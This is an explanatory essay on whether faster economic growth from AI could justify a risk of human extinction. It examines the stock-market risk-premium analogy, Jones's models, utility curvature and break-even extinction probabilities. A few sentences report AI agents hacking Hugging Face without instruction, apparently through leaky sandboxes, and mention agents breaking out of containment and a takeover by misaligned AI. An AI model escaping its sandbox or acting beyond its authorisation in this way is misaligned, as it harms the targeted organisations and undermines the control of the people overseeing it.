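# Can economic gains from AI justify a risk of human extinction? The risk-premium argument and its flaws

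## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Advanced AI could make economies grow much faster, but some people building it think it could also kill everyone. How large an extinction probability, if any, would be worth accepting for much faster growth? "Extinction probability" means the total chance that developing or using advanced AI ever kills all humans.

Some people answer by analogy with the stock market. Investors accept the risk of a crash because shares return more on average than safe government debt, so perhaps a society should accept a small risk of extinction because AI would raise its growth. Economists have gone further and calculated what probability of extinction would be acceptable. To follow either argument, readers need a few ideas from economics and must distinguish several kinds of probability that people often confuse in public debate.

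### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced his resignation on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He argued that the companies' safety work is inadequate given the pressure it operates under, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to take such a risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon did not call the safety work fake. The post passed 150 million views within days, according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

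Researchers had quit AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

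Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", according to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay that disputes the whole framing. The blogger Scott Alexander has put the probability higher, between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a sceptical reply to him.

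Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, rejects all of this. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to. LeCun blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes (the sealed-off environments where companies test their models) and called such incidents "totally preventable".

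Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes a narrower objection. He accepts that people at the companies believe what they say, but he has never seen any of them explain, with any sophistication, how a hostile superintelligence that wanted humans gone would manage to kill every one of them. His objection is specific to extinction and does not rule out lesser disasters.

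These figures are personal judgements, and how far to rely on them is a separate question, but they show why it would matter what level of risk is acceptable. If the limit were 5%, someone who shared Hubinger's estimate would have to stop, while someone who shared LeCun's could carry on. The public seems closer to Hubinger. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a 9 September survey of roughly 2,300 people in which 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, though critics have accused the polling firm of asking leading questions about AI.

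Coxon and Marks also reported why companies keep building something their own staff fear. The reasons they gave were commercial pressure and the belief that a less responsible competitor would get there first, with hardly any mention of growth. This defence is separate from the one that weighs growth against extinction, and a person can accept either and reject the other. People who argue from the race think the danger will come whether or not their own company takes part, so they need to consider only how much their company changes the risk, while people who argue from growth think the risk is worth taking even if everyone could agree to stop.

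### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the maximum probability of an existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as they have answers. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

Aaronson would accept a 2% risk of existential catastrophe in exchange for knowledge, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, what preceded the Big Bang, and why there is anything at all. It is unclear from the post whether he would accept a higher or lower risk for faster economic growth. The risk is also broader than extinction, since an existential catastrophe can leave survivors.

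Some readers took Aaronson's 2% limit for a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, published in March 2023, he pointed out that he had never said it was one. He then put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at around 2%. This forecast happens to equal his limit, but a decision requires comparing the two. A commenter under the February post, who thought nobody could reasonably put the risk below 30%, had already made that comparison. At that level of risk, a 2% limit rules out going ahead. Hubinger's estimate is also at least five times the limit.

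Aaronson still favoured proceeding, "with extreme caution", partly because he thought the AI race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity as in destroying it. Even without AI, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century, from nuclear war, climate change or something else, at well above 2%. If AI might prevent some of those catastrophes, its net addition to the total risk is smaller than the risk it causes.

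Some of what he hoped for has since arrived. In September 2026 Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, wrote that "the wild prophecies have come true", including prophecies that AI would solve major mathematical problems and that AI agents would break out of containment. Two months later, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The Faust parameter describes a single all-or-nothing draw, but in practice both the knowledge and the evidence about the danger are arriving gradually.

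### Expected utility and curvature

The usual way to compare a risky option with a safe one is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. This figure is an average over 999 cases in 1,000 where the work would make no difference and one where it would save everyone.

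Expected utility follows the same procedure with utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for people, in place of lives or dollars. Suppose life with advanced AI has a utility of 10 and extinction has a utility of 0. A gamble with a 90% chance of the first and a 10% chance of the second has an expected utility of 9. If life without AI also has a utility of 9, the gamble is exactly as good as staying put, and 10% is the break-even extinction probability: the highest one at which going ahead still comes out no worse. In general,

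break-even probability = 1 − (utility without AI ÷ utility with AI).

The answer then depends on how much better life with AI would be, and utility does not grow in proportion to the economy. An extra thousand dollars changes a poor person's life more than a rich person's. Economists use a number, γ (gamma), called the curvature of utility, to describe how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half of what it was if γ = 1, a quarter if γ = 2 and an eighth if γ = 3.

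At γ = 1, known as logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. Utility therefore rises slowly but has no upper limit. Above γ = 1 it has a ceiling. If γ = 2 and consumption *c* is measured as a multiple of today's level, utility is a constant minus 1/*c*. Doubling consumption then adds 0.5, and multiplying it by a million adds just under 1, so the first doubling provides half of all the utility that growth could ever add. This ceiling makes it harder to justify risking extinction for growth, because extinction takes away all utility, while growth can add only what remains below the ceiling.

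Curvature also measures dislike of financial risk. Suppose a coin toss will either double a person's consumption or halve it. At γ = 1 they are indifferent to taking the bet, since doubling adds as much utility as halving removes. At γ = 2 they refuse, because halving removes 1 unit of utility and doubling adds only 0.5.

### The value of a statistical life

Utility has no natural unit, so anyone weighing growth against death needs evidence of how people trade money for safety. The standard evidence is the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they pay $10 million and can expect one fewer death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

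US policymakers use roughly that figure. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies it to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. So by ordinary official valuations of life, even an extinction risk that sounds small is very costly to accept.

The figure is based on small risks, so it is no guide to what a person would take in exchange for certain death. Payments can't keep rising in proportion to the risk, because people can only spend what they have. And because the figure measures what individuals pay to protect themselves while the rest of the world carries on, it leaves out anything they might lose if everyone else died too.

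### Discount rates, one-time risks and yearly risks

Both the growth and the possible loss stretch far into the future, so a model needs an assumption about how much later welfare counts. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. Welfare a century from now counts for about 14% as much as the same welfare today at a rate of 2%, and about 90% as much at 0.1%. An unending stream of equally good years is worth 50 such years at 2% and 1,000 at 0.1%. A low rate therefore makes extinction a far greater loss, but it also raises the value of faster growth, whose benefits build up over time.

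This rate applies to welfare and differs from interest rates on money. We value a future dollar less partly because future people will probably be richer and need it less, but curvature already accounts for that.

The total risk of extinction depends on how long the danger lasts and on the hazard rate, which is the chance of extinction in a given year if humanity has survived until then. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade, spread evenly, is a hazard rate of about 1.05% a year. If the danger ends after the decade, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving it, however long the future lasts. If the same hazard rate continues for a century, that chance falls to about 35%.

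Hubinger's statement covers only ten years. Someone who thinks of AI as a single dangerous transition will treat the risk in those years as most of the total, while someone who expects each new generation of systems to bring new danger will treat it as only the first part. The extinction probability in the opening question is the total, so we have to add up a yearly rate over the years it lasts before comparing the two.

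### Extinction and other permanent catastrophes

Many published estimates cover more than extinction. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly severe outcomes", as Nolan reports the wording. Marks used nearly the same wording in 2026, and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked which outcomes are similarly bad.

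People who use the phrase usually mean a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover, a permanent dictatorship, or a world in which AI systems hold all the power and humans survive only as long as those systems allow it. Philosophers call any of these outcomes, or extinction itself, an "existential catastrophe", the term in Aaronson's definition.

The grouping is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-run prospects, since all of these outcomes would permanently ruin them, but it causes problems in a calculation about growth. An estimate for the whole group gives only an upper limit on the chance of extinction, and we can't tell how much of the survey's 5% the respondents assigned to everyone dying. The losses also differ. The value of a statistical life puts a price on death, but it can't be used to value a future in which eight billion people survive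 under permanent tyranny. In an expected-utility calculation, extinction has a utility of zero. A permanent catastrophe with survivors could have a utility above zero if their lives were still worth living, or below zero if their lives were bad enough.

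## What a risk premium is, and how the argument applies it to AI

Over the long run, shares have returned much more than safe debt. Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, compared the two in the United States from 1889 to 1978. After inflation, shares returned 6.98% a year on average, while short-term debt that almost never defaulted returned 0.80%. The gap of 6.18 percentage points is the equity premium, the best-known example of a risk premium. It varied widely by decade, from less than 0.2 points a year between 1929 and 1938 to more than 18 between 1949 and 1958.

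The argument for accepting some extinction risk borrows from this history, so it matters what the premium pays for.

### Why shares pay more than safe debt

Investors earn a premium on assets that lose value when people are already short of money, because losing a dollar then hurts more than losing one in a boom. They don't earn a premium for every kind of risk, so the usual short explanation for the premium on shares, that shares are risky, is incomplete.

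Suppose booms and slumps are equally likely, and people consume 10% more than usual in a boom and 10% less in a slump. A bond pays $100 either way. A share pays $120 in a boom and $80 in a slump, so it also pays $100 on average. If γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth 1.23 times its usual value in the slump and 0.83 times in the boom. The share pays more when an extra dollar is worth less, so investors will pay about 4% less for it than for the bond. Anyone who buys the share at that price earns about 4% more on average than a bondholder, and this extra return is the risk premium.

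Economists condense this into a formula:

equity premium ≈ γ × covariance of share returns with consumption growth.

Covariance measures how much two quantities move together. In the example, share returns swing by 20% and consumption by 10%, always in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Multiplying by γ = 2 gives the 4% premium. An asset whose returns were unrelated to consumption would earn no premium, however much they varied. People buy insurance even though they lose money on it on average, because it pays out when they are short of money.

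The formula follows from a condition that holds for every asset people are content to own. Someone who buys one more dollar's worth gives up the utility of that dollar today. Next year they get back *R* dollars, each worth whatever an extra dollar is worth by then. In symbols,

u′(consumption today) = β × E[u′(consumption next year) × R],

where u′ is the utility of one more dollar, β is the weight on next year's welfare and E is the average over everything that might happen. If *R* tends to be low when u′ is high, the average *R* has to be higher to keep the two sides equal.

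### The equity premium puzzle

Mehra and Prescott asked whether this reasoning could account for a premium of six points. They built a model economy in which a single share entitles its owner to everything the economy produces, and they matched its ups and downs to the American record. Consumption had grown fairly smoothly, by an average of 1.83% a year with a standard deviation of 3.57 points. They then tried values of γ up to 10 and kept only the results in which safe debt paid between 0% and 4%. The largest premium they could get was 0.35 points.

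A higher γ doesn't solve the problem. In a growing economy people expect to be richer later, and with a high γ they put little value on extra dollars they will receive when rich. They will lend only at high interest, so the model's safe rate rises far above the actual safe rate. The model's rate was already at least 3.7% at γ = 2.

Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, repeated the calculation with the steadier consumption of the decades after 1954. At γ = 4 he got a premium of 0.16 points. Reaching the observed premium of about 7 points would have required a γ of 175. Someone with that γ would value a dollar nearly six times as much after a 1% fall in consumption, and nobody behaves that way.

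### Rare disasters as the explanation

Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, kept Mehra and Prescott's model and added a small chance of a crash, which halves output in his main example. With a 0.08% chance of this each year, or about once in 1,250 years, and a γ of 7, he got a premium of 6.18 percentage points and a safe rate of 0.82%, almost exactly the historical figures. Such a rare event can matter this much because, at γ = 7, a dollar is worth 128 times as much once consumption has halved. On this account, shareholders seem overpaid in a century without such a crash because they were, in Rietz's words, "compensated for the crashes that happened not to occur".

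Much depends on how bad the crash is. When Rietz assumed a fall in output of only a quarter, he needed a yearly chance of at least 0.8% and a γ above 8. Barro thought most economists had dismissed the idea because they believed such disasters were too rare and too small, so he counted them. Across 35 countries in the twentieth century, he found 60 episodes in which output per person fell by at least 15%, or a 1.7% chance per country per year. The average fall was 29%. American output per person fell by 31% between 1929 and 1933, and in Germany and Greece it fell by 64% around the Second World War.

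With these disasters in the model and γ = 4, the premium rises from 0.16 points to 3.6. It rises to 5.4, close to the real premium, once Barro allows for company debt, which makes shares riskier than the economy as a whole. At γ = 3 the model's premium is only 2.4 points, so the explanation still works only if people dislike large losses quite strongly. Barro's model treats each disaster as instantaneous, though the real ones took years, but he found that this made little difference to the result.

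His figures for returns show why investors value safe debt in a crisis. In the Great Depression, shares lost an average of 15.3% a year in the countries with data, while government bills gained 7.5%. During the Second World War, however, bills lost 18% a year, mostly through inflation, and shares lost 13.5%. The premium therefore compensates shareholders for the risk of disasters in which safe debt holds its value better than shares and people survive to spend it, and extinction would leave no survivors.

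Mehra later concluded, in *The equity premium puzzle*, that the equity premium is not a reward for bearing risk that investors cannot diversify away. If he is right, share returns are poor evidence of how much compensation people demand for accepting danger.

### A closer parallel: a bond that may default

A loan to a borrower who may go bankrupt is a better comparison than shares, because share prices go up and down every day, while extinction happens once or never.

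Suppose safe debt pays 3% a year. A risky borrower has a 1% chance of defaulting in any given year, and a lender who suffers a default recovers nothing. If the lender is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average return matters, the yield *y* on the risky loan must satisfy

0.99 × (1 + y) = 1.03,

so *y* is 4.04%. A 1% hazard rate therefore calls for about one extra percentage point of yield. A 2% hazard calls for about two, and if the lender could recover half of what the borrower owed, a 1% hazard would call for only half a point.

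The extra point only makes up for expected losses, leaving the lender with the same 3% on average, so strictly speaking it is not a risk premium. A lender who dislikes risk will want a higher rate than that, especially if borrowers tend to default in slumps. The equity premium is the gap between the average returns on stocks and safe assets, so it already takes losses in bad years into account. People who argue that a 1% risk is acceptable as long as it adds a point of growth have covered only the expected loss.

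People who make the risk-premium argument also misjudge how much economic gain would compensate for a risk of extinction, because a lender who suffers a default loses the loan but is still alive. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, by spreading a $10 million value of a statistical life over 40 remaining years. Yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. In his simplest model, accepting a 1% chance of extinction therefore makes sense only if it brings a lasting rise in consumption of about 6%. The required rise gets larger as people get richer, because each year of life becomes worth more to them.

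A lender who fears that a bond will default also discounts distant payments more than near ones, because the borrower has more time to fail. If the chance of default is 1% a year, a payment promised in 50 years has about a 60% chance of arriving. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the risk of human extinction works the same way and must be part of any discount rate. They treat the risk of individual death differently because people can partly or wholly hedge against it by having children.

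### The argument in seven premises

An investor usually takes the risk as given and asks what return would be enough. The argument about AI takes the return as given and asks how much risk it could justify. Its premises are:

1. Advanced AI would raise long-run growth greatly.
2. The gains from growth and the loss from extinction belong on one scale of welfare.
3. Extinction is like a bad return: a large loss that counts in proportion to its probability, so that good enough odds outweigh it.
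4. The choice is to accept or refuse the gamble at a given extinction probability.
5. The reward goes to the people who bear the risk, and market prices show how much reward is enough.
6. The interests of people now alive, or of a future discounted at an ordinary rate, settle the matter.
7. People know the extinction probability well enough to compare it with a limit.

It follows that society should go ahead with advanced AI whenever the extinction probability is below the break-even level.

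This argument is a reconstruction. Economists who model the choice do not seem to use the phrase "risk premium" for AI extinction risk. Jones writes about "gambles", an "A.I. Benefit-Cost ratio" (the growth rate divided by the hazard rate) and an "existential risk cutoff" (the break-even extinction probability). He also does not endorse the conclusion. He wrote that his paper was not meant to give a sharp answer to the question "Should we shut down A.I.?", and several of his calculations support great caution.

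The terms match up as follows.

| In finance | In the argument about AI |
|---|---|
| Safe government debt | Carrying on without advanced AI |
| Shares, or a risky bond | Developing and using advanced AI |
| Extra average return, or extra yield | Extra economic growth |
| Crash or default | Human extinction |
| Yearly chance of default | Yearly chance of extinction |
| Amount recovered after default | Nothing |
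| Smallest premium an investor will accept for a given risk | Largest extinction probability worth accepting for a given gain (the break-even probability) |

Jones's models supply much of what the argument needs. He assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, compared with the 2% the United States has averaged for 150 years. Living standards would then double about every seven years instead of every 35. He describes this assumption as giving AI the benefit of the doubt, since it would require the number of researchers, human or artificial, to grow at least five times as fast as it does now.

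The argument compares economic gains with extinction by expected utility, assigning extinction a utility of zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) likewise weighs scenarios that range from unprecedented abundance to extinction after a misaligned AI takes over. A person who thinks that no amount of consumption is comparable to the end of humanity will reject the argument at this step. But that position is hard to hold consistently, because people regularly accept small risks to their own lives for money.

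Jones's second model treats the choice to adopt AI as a yes-or-no decision. AI either kills everyone as soon as society adopts it or never does, and a planner goes ahead if the probability of extinction is below the cutoff. He acknowledges that this leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. His main calculations discount future welfare at 1% a year after allowing for births, on top of an ordinary death rate of 1%. His first model uses yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%, which he says are "completely made up". Barro could count 60 disasters, but there is no comparable record of extinctions caused by AI, and there never could be, because no one would survive to consult it.

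Jones's paper does not support the claim that market prices show how much reward is enough. That claim comes only from the investment analogy, and a person can reject it and still accept Jones's calculation. It is also the premise that the stock market supports least. Axios asked financial analysts about extinction two days after Coxon's resignation, in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). Naveen Sarma of S&P answered that whether a company might end civilisation "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings". If anything, investors saw the warnings as good for business, because governments and companies would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an operational failure like the flawed update that wiped out much of the security firm CrowdStrike's market value.

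So investors may be buying AI shares without demanding a higher return for extinction risk. They could think the risk is negligible, or see no point in worrying about a loss they could never hedge, and we can't tell which from the share price alone. We might learn more from other prices. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) works out what standard theory predicts for asset prices if investors expect AI to bring either rapid growth or extinction.

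### Why the analogy appeals, and where it turns round

Most people with savings have learned that avoiding every risk is expensive. Someone who kept all their money in safe debt through the twentieth century missed most of the gains. In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, the investment writer Joe Wiggins (2026) points out that a bad quarter can frighten investors more than the risk of not staying invested for the long term, which does them more harm. Someone who has learned that lesson can hear a warning about AI as one more reason to sell just before prices rise.

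The analogy is also right that the reward and the danger come from the same source. Shareholders can't earn the premium without bearing the risk of a crash. Jones makes the same point about AI, that a system capable of transforming living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten survival. An AI too weak to kill anyone may also be too weak to deliver 10% growth. The summary of his talk to Markus Academy (2023), a series of economics webinars run from Princeton, uses the investor's vocabulary when it says that his first model makes "the tradeoff between risk and reward clear".

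Extinction by AI differs from Barro's disasters because no one would be left to recover. Even the worst of those disasters left a country with more than a third of its output, and Germany was rich again within a generation. The two risks can still look alike because their yearly probabilities are similar. Barro's disasters struck a typical country with a probability of 1.7% a year, and people went on investing. Hubinger's 10% over a decade comes to a little over 1% a year.

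The same comparison can persuade people to refuse the risk. Sammartino, who writes a popular technology blog, asks readers to imagine an investment that might make them rich but requires everything they own and has a 5–10% chance of going to zero. He wouldn't consider it "even for a second". Wiggins imagines a technology that provides cheap, abundant nuclear power but has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and expects most people would hold off. He thinks people react differently to AI because it feels benign and its dangers feel abstract, whereas the word "nuclear" makes them think of bombs and meltdowns.

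Much talk of a bet on AI is about money, not survival. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, a listener asked the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) whether guardrails would mean losing America's bet on AI. Wolfers replied that people should get "a little more comfortable with losing that bet". He meant the money invested so far, which he put at a year or two of economic growth. A country can recover from losing that much, as many of the countries Barro studied did after losing far more.

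Stock returns may also support the argument less than its supporters expect. To explain the equity premium by rare disasters, Barro's model needs a γ of about 4, and Rietz's needs one between about 5 and 9 when a disaster halves output. At γ = 4, the first doubling of consumption provides seven-eighths of all the utility that growth could add, which leaves very little further gain to weigh against extinction. Anyone who cites stock returns as proof that people accept danger for a reward should also accept the γ that explains those returns. They could instead follow Mehra and deny that the premium is payment for risk, but then they can't use the returns to show how much reward is enough.

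Two points soften this. These models use a single γ both for people's dislike of risk and for how much they gain from getting richer over time, and Barro notes that other economists have separated the two. The studies of saving, farming and trade that Mehra and Prescott collected also point to a lower γ, mostly between 1 and 2. Even within that narrower range, the acceptable extinction probability changes greatly.

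## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

The acceptable extinction probability depends more on whether γ is closer to 1 or to 3 than on most things anyone could learn about AI's effect on growth. Jones showed this with two models in *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in a journal in 2024. Both models accept the argument's first two premises, that AI would greatly raise growth and that the gains from growth belong on the same scale as the loss from extinction.

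### The value of a year of life

Jones imagines a planner who wants the highest expected utility for everyone and has to decide how long to run a dangerous AI. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate *g*, and the hazard rate of extinction is δ. After *T* years the planner switches it off, and any survivors go on consuming the same amount forever. To keep the algebra short, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so *T* is really a measure of how intensively people use the AI. Expected utility is then proportional to

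e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT)),

which is the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of what the survivors consume.

Suppose the planner is thinking about one more year. Growth would add *g* × *c* dollars to each person's consumption, and each of those dollars is worth u′(c), the utility of one more dollar. Against that stands a probability δ of losing all utility, u(c). Another year makes sense as long as

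δ × u(c) < g × c × u′(c).

Dividing both sides by c × u′(c) gives a simpler rule:

δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and is about 6 for the average American. The rule doesn't depend on population size or the discount rate, because the extra consumption and the lost lives affect the same people over the same endless future.

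So a hazard rate of 1% a year requires growth of more than 6% a year, whereas the lender in the bond example needed only about one extra point of yield. Both follow the same rule with different values of v. People value a year of life at far more than they spend in it, so v is well above 1. If utility rose in exact proportion to consumption, a year of life would be worth only the consumption in it, v would equal 1, and one point of growth would offset one point of hazard.

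If AI brings growth of 10%, the planner would switch it on at any hazard rate up to 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. Hubinger's estimate is a little over 1% a year, so a planner who accepted it and expected 10% growth would switch the AI on. With growth of 5%, the limit falls to about 0.8% a year, and the same planner would leave the AI off.

### When to stop

As people get richer, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption (v), rises because they have more to lose and an extra dollar benefits them less. With 10% growth and a 1% hazard rate, the planner continues with AI until v has risen from 6 to 10, and the time this takes depends on γ.

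| γ | v(c), with today's consumption as 1 | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of 10% growth | Total extinction probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

At γ = 1 the natural logarithm of consumption has to rise by 4, a 55-fold increase in consumption. For comparison, American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Forty years at a 1% hazard rate leaves a 67% chance of survival, so this planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction for that increase. At γ = 2 the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer.

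If the hazard rate is 2% instead, the planner never starts, because 2 times 6 is 12, which is more than 10. This holds for every γ, because Jones sets the value of a year of life today at 6 in all three cases, and curvature matters only once people have begun to get richer. A planner with logarithmic utility therefore goes from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none when the estimated hazard rate rises from 1% to 2% a year. It's hard to see how anyone could know the hazard rate that precisely.

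The model also overstates the gains from AI by assuming that consumption would not grow without it. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* assumes 2% annual growth whenever the AI is off, and spreads the risk over time. In one case, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer uses the AI at all. The change is modest when AI-driven growth is very fast, because 2% a year adds little for people who are already so rich.

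### One risk, taken once

In Jones's other model, society makes a yes-or-no choice about adopting AI, which either kills everyone immediately or never does. If people survive, growth is 10% a year forever, compared with 2% without AI. The effective discount rate, which includes ordinary deaths, is 2% a year. The break-even extinction probability is 35% for a γ just above 1, 4.9% for γ = 2 and 1.9% for γ = 3. These figures exclude health gains, which would raise them a great deal.

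Jones also considers the case where AI delivers infinite consumption immediately. This is physically impossible, but it gives an upper bound on the value of growth, which takes only a few steps to derive when γ = 2.

When γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption as 1. It is 6 today, and it can never exceed 7. Infinite consumption would lift everyone to the ceiling, which closes a gap equal to one-seventh of the ceiling. Ordinary growth would have closed the gap anyway, though more slowly. A constant gap discounted at 2% a year adds up to 50 years' worth of today's gap. A gap that also shrinks by 2% a year adds up to only 25. So AI can claim credit for half of what the gap first suggests:

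break-even probability = 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or about 7.1%.

With 10% growth, the gap takes time to close, and the remainder adds up to a little over 8 years' worth, so the break-even probability is 4.9%. Infinite wealth overnight would justify only about two percentage points more extinction risk than 10% growth. For γ = 3, the same steps give 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6%.

This result comes entirely from the ceiling on utility. At γ = 2, and with a year of life worth six years of consumption, the average American already has six-sevenths of the utility that any amount of money could provide. Growth can add at most the remaining seventh, which is small compared with the six-sevenths that people would lose in an extinction.

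When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility) or below, utility has no ceiling, so the planner would accept any probability of extinction short of certainty in exchange for infinite consumption. At γ = 1.01, the planner would still accept a 93% chance.

A defender of taking more risk can reasonably dispute the claim that Americans are six-sevenths of the way to the best life money could buy. That limit comes from taking a formula that fits choices at ordinary incomes and extending it to incomes no one has ever had. The formula also assumes that consuming more means having more of the goods that already exist, whereas AI might bring goods that no one can buy today at any price, as antibiotics were in 1870. This reply is strongest for medicine, where the gain is extra life. It is weaker for comforts and entertainment, which rich people can already buy in quantity without seeming to get much more out of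 life.

### The evidence on γ

Growiec and Prettner put γ between 0.7 and 2, a range they say comfortably covers the reasonable estimates in the empirical literature. They treat 1.5 as realistic and say that most estimates for individuals are above 1. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, also puts the measured value at around 1.5. So the estimates cluster where the break-even probability changes fastest. In Jones's one-time-risk formula, γ = 1.5 gives a break-even probability of about 10% for 10% growth and 17% for infinite wealth, roughly twice the figures for γ = 2.

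Jones has a different reason for preferring a γ above 1. He finds it "unappealing" that a planner with logarithmic utility would take any gamble short of certain death for infinite consumption. Rejecting a value of γ because of what it implies is a fair way to argue about ethics, but it isn't a measurement. The argument also depends on consumption being infinite. With 10% growth, the same planner accepts an extinction risk of about 36%, which most people would still find alarming but is far below 100%.

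harsimony takes an argument from investing that bears directly on the stock-market analogy. An investor with logarithmic utility would follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing how much to stake on a favourable bet. Professional traders mostly find that rule too volatile, possibly because it goes badly wrong when they misjudge the odds. If logarithmic utility is too bold for a share portfolio, it is hard to defend for a gamble with everyone's life, where the odds are much harder to judge.

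The behavior of poor people is also evidence against a high γ. At γ = 2, Jones's formula puts the utility of life at zero for anyone who consumes a seventh as much as an average American does today, and makes life worse than death for anyone who consumes less. But Americans in 1870 had about an eighteenth of today's income, people in the poorest countries have about a fiftieth, and most people in history lived hardly better than that. Most of these people have wanted to stay alive and gone to great lengths to do it. At γ = 3 the threshold is higher still, at more than a quarter of American consumption. Even at γ = 1.5 it is a sixteenth, which is slightly more than Americans had in 1870. With logarithmic utility it drops to one four-hundredth, which is low enough to avoid the problem.

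So if a year of life is worth what Jones says it is, no single γ much above 1 can describe both rich and poor people. Utility could still have a ceiling, because curvature could be mild at low incomes and sharper at high ones, and only the curvature at high incomes matters for deciding whether rich countries should take risks to get richer. But the formula already fails for real people with low incomes, which is a reason not to trust it very far at incomes well above today's.

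As in the models of share returns, γ represents two preferences here: people's wish to even out their consumption over time and their willingness to risk extinction. Growiec and Prettner see no obvious reason why the two should match, and they call the subject "uncharted territory".

### Why poorer people might accept more risk

If v rises with income, the risk worth accepting depends on how much a person consumes. Take γ = 2 and growth of 10%. For someone with half the average American's consumption, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption, so an extinction risk of up to 4% a year would be worth accepting. For someone with twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption, and the limit is below 0.8%. At γ = 1 the two limits are much closer, at about 1.9% and 1.5%.

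Jones concludes that people on low incomes, whether in poor countries or the United States, would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards. Doubling a poor family's income can pay for clean water or a child's schooling, whereas a rich family might spend the extra money on a second holiday home. The same reasoning implies that well-paid AI researchers in San Francisco should be among the people least willing to take the risk.

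The argument works only if the people who bear the extinction risk also benefit from the growth. In Jones's models, everyone receives the average gain, but there are reasons to doubt that AI would spread the gains so evenly.

### How much growth to expect

Everything so far has assumed growth of 10% or more a year, which people who work in AI predict. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects some of their forecasts. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of the essay "Situational Awareness", thinks growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, tells people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which would mean 100% annual growth if the economy doubled every year.

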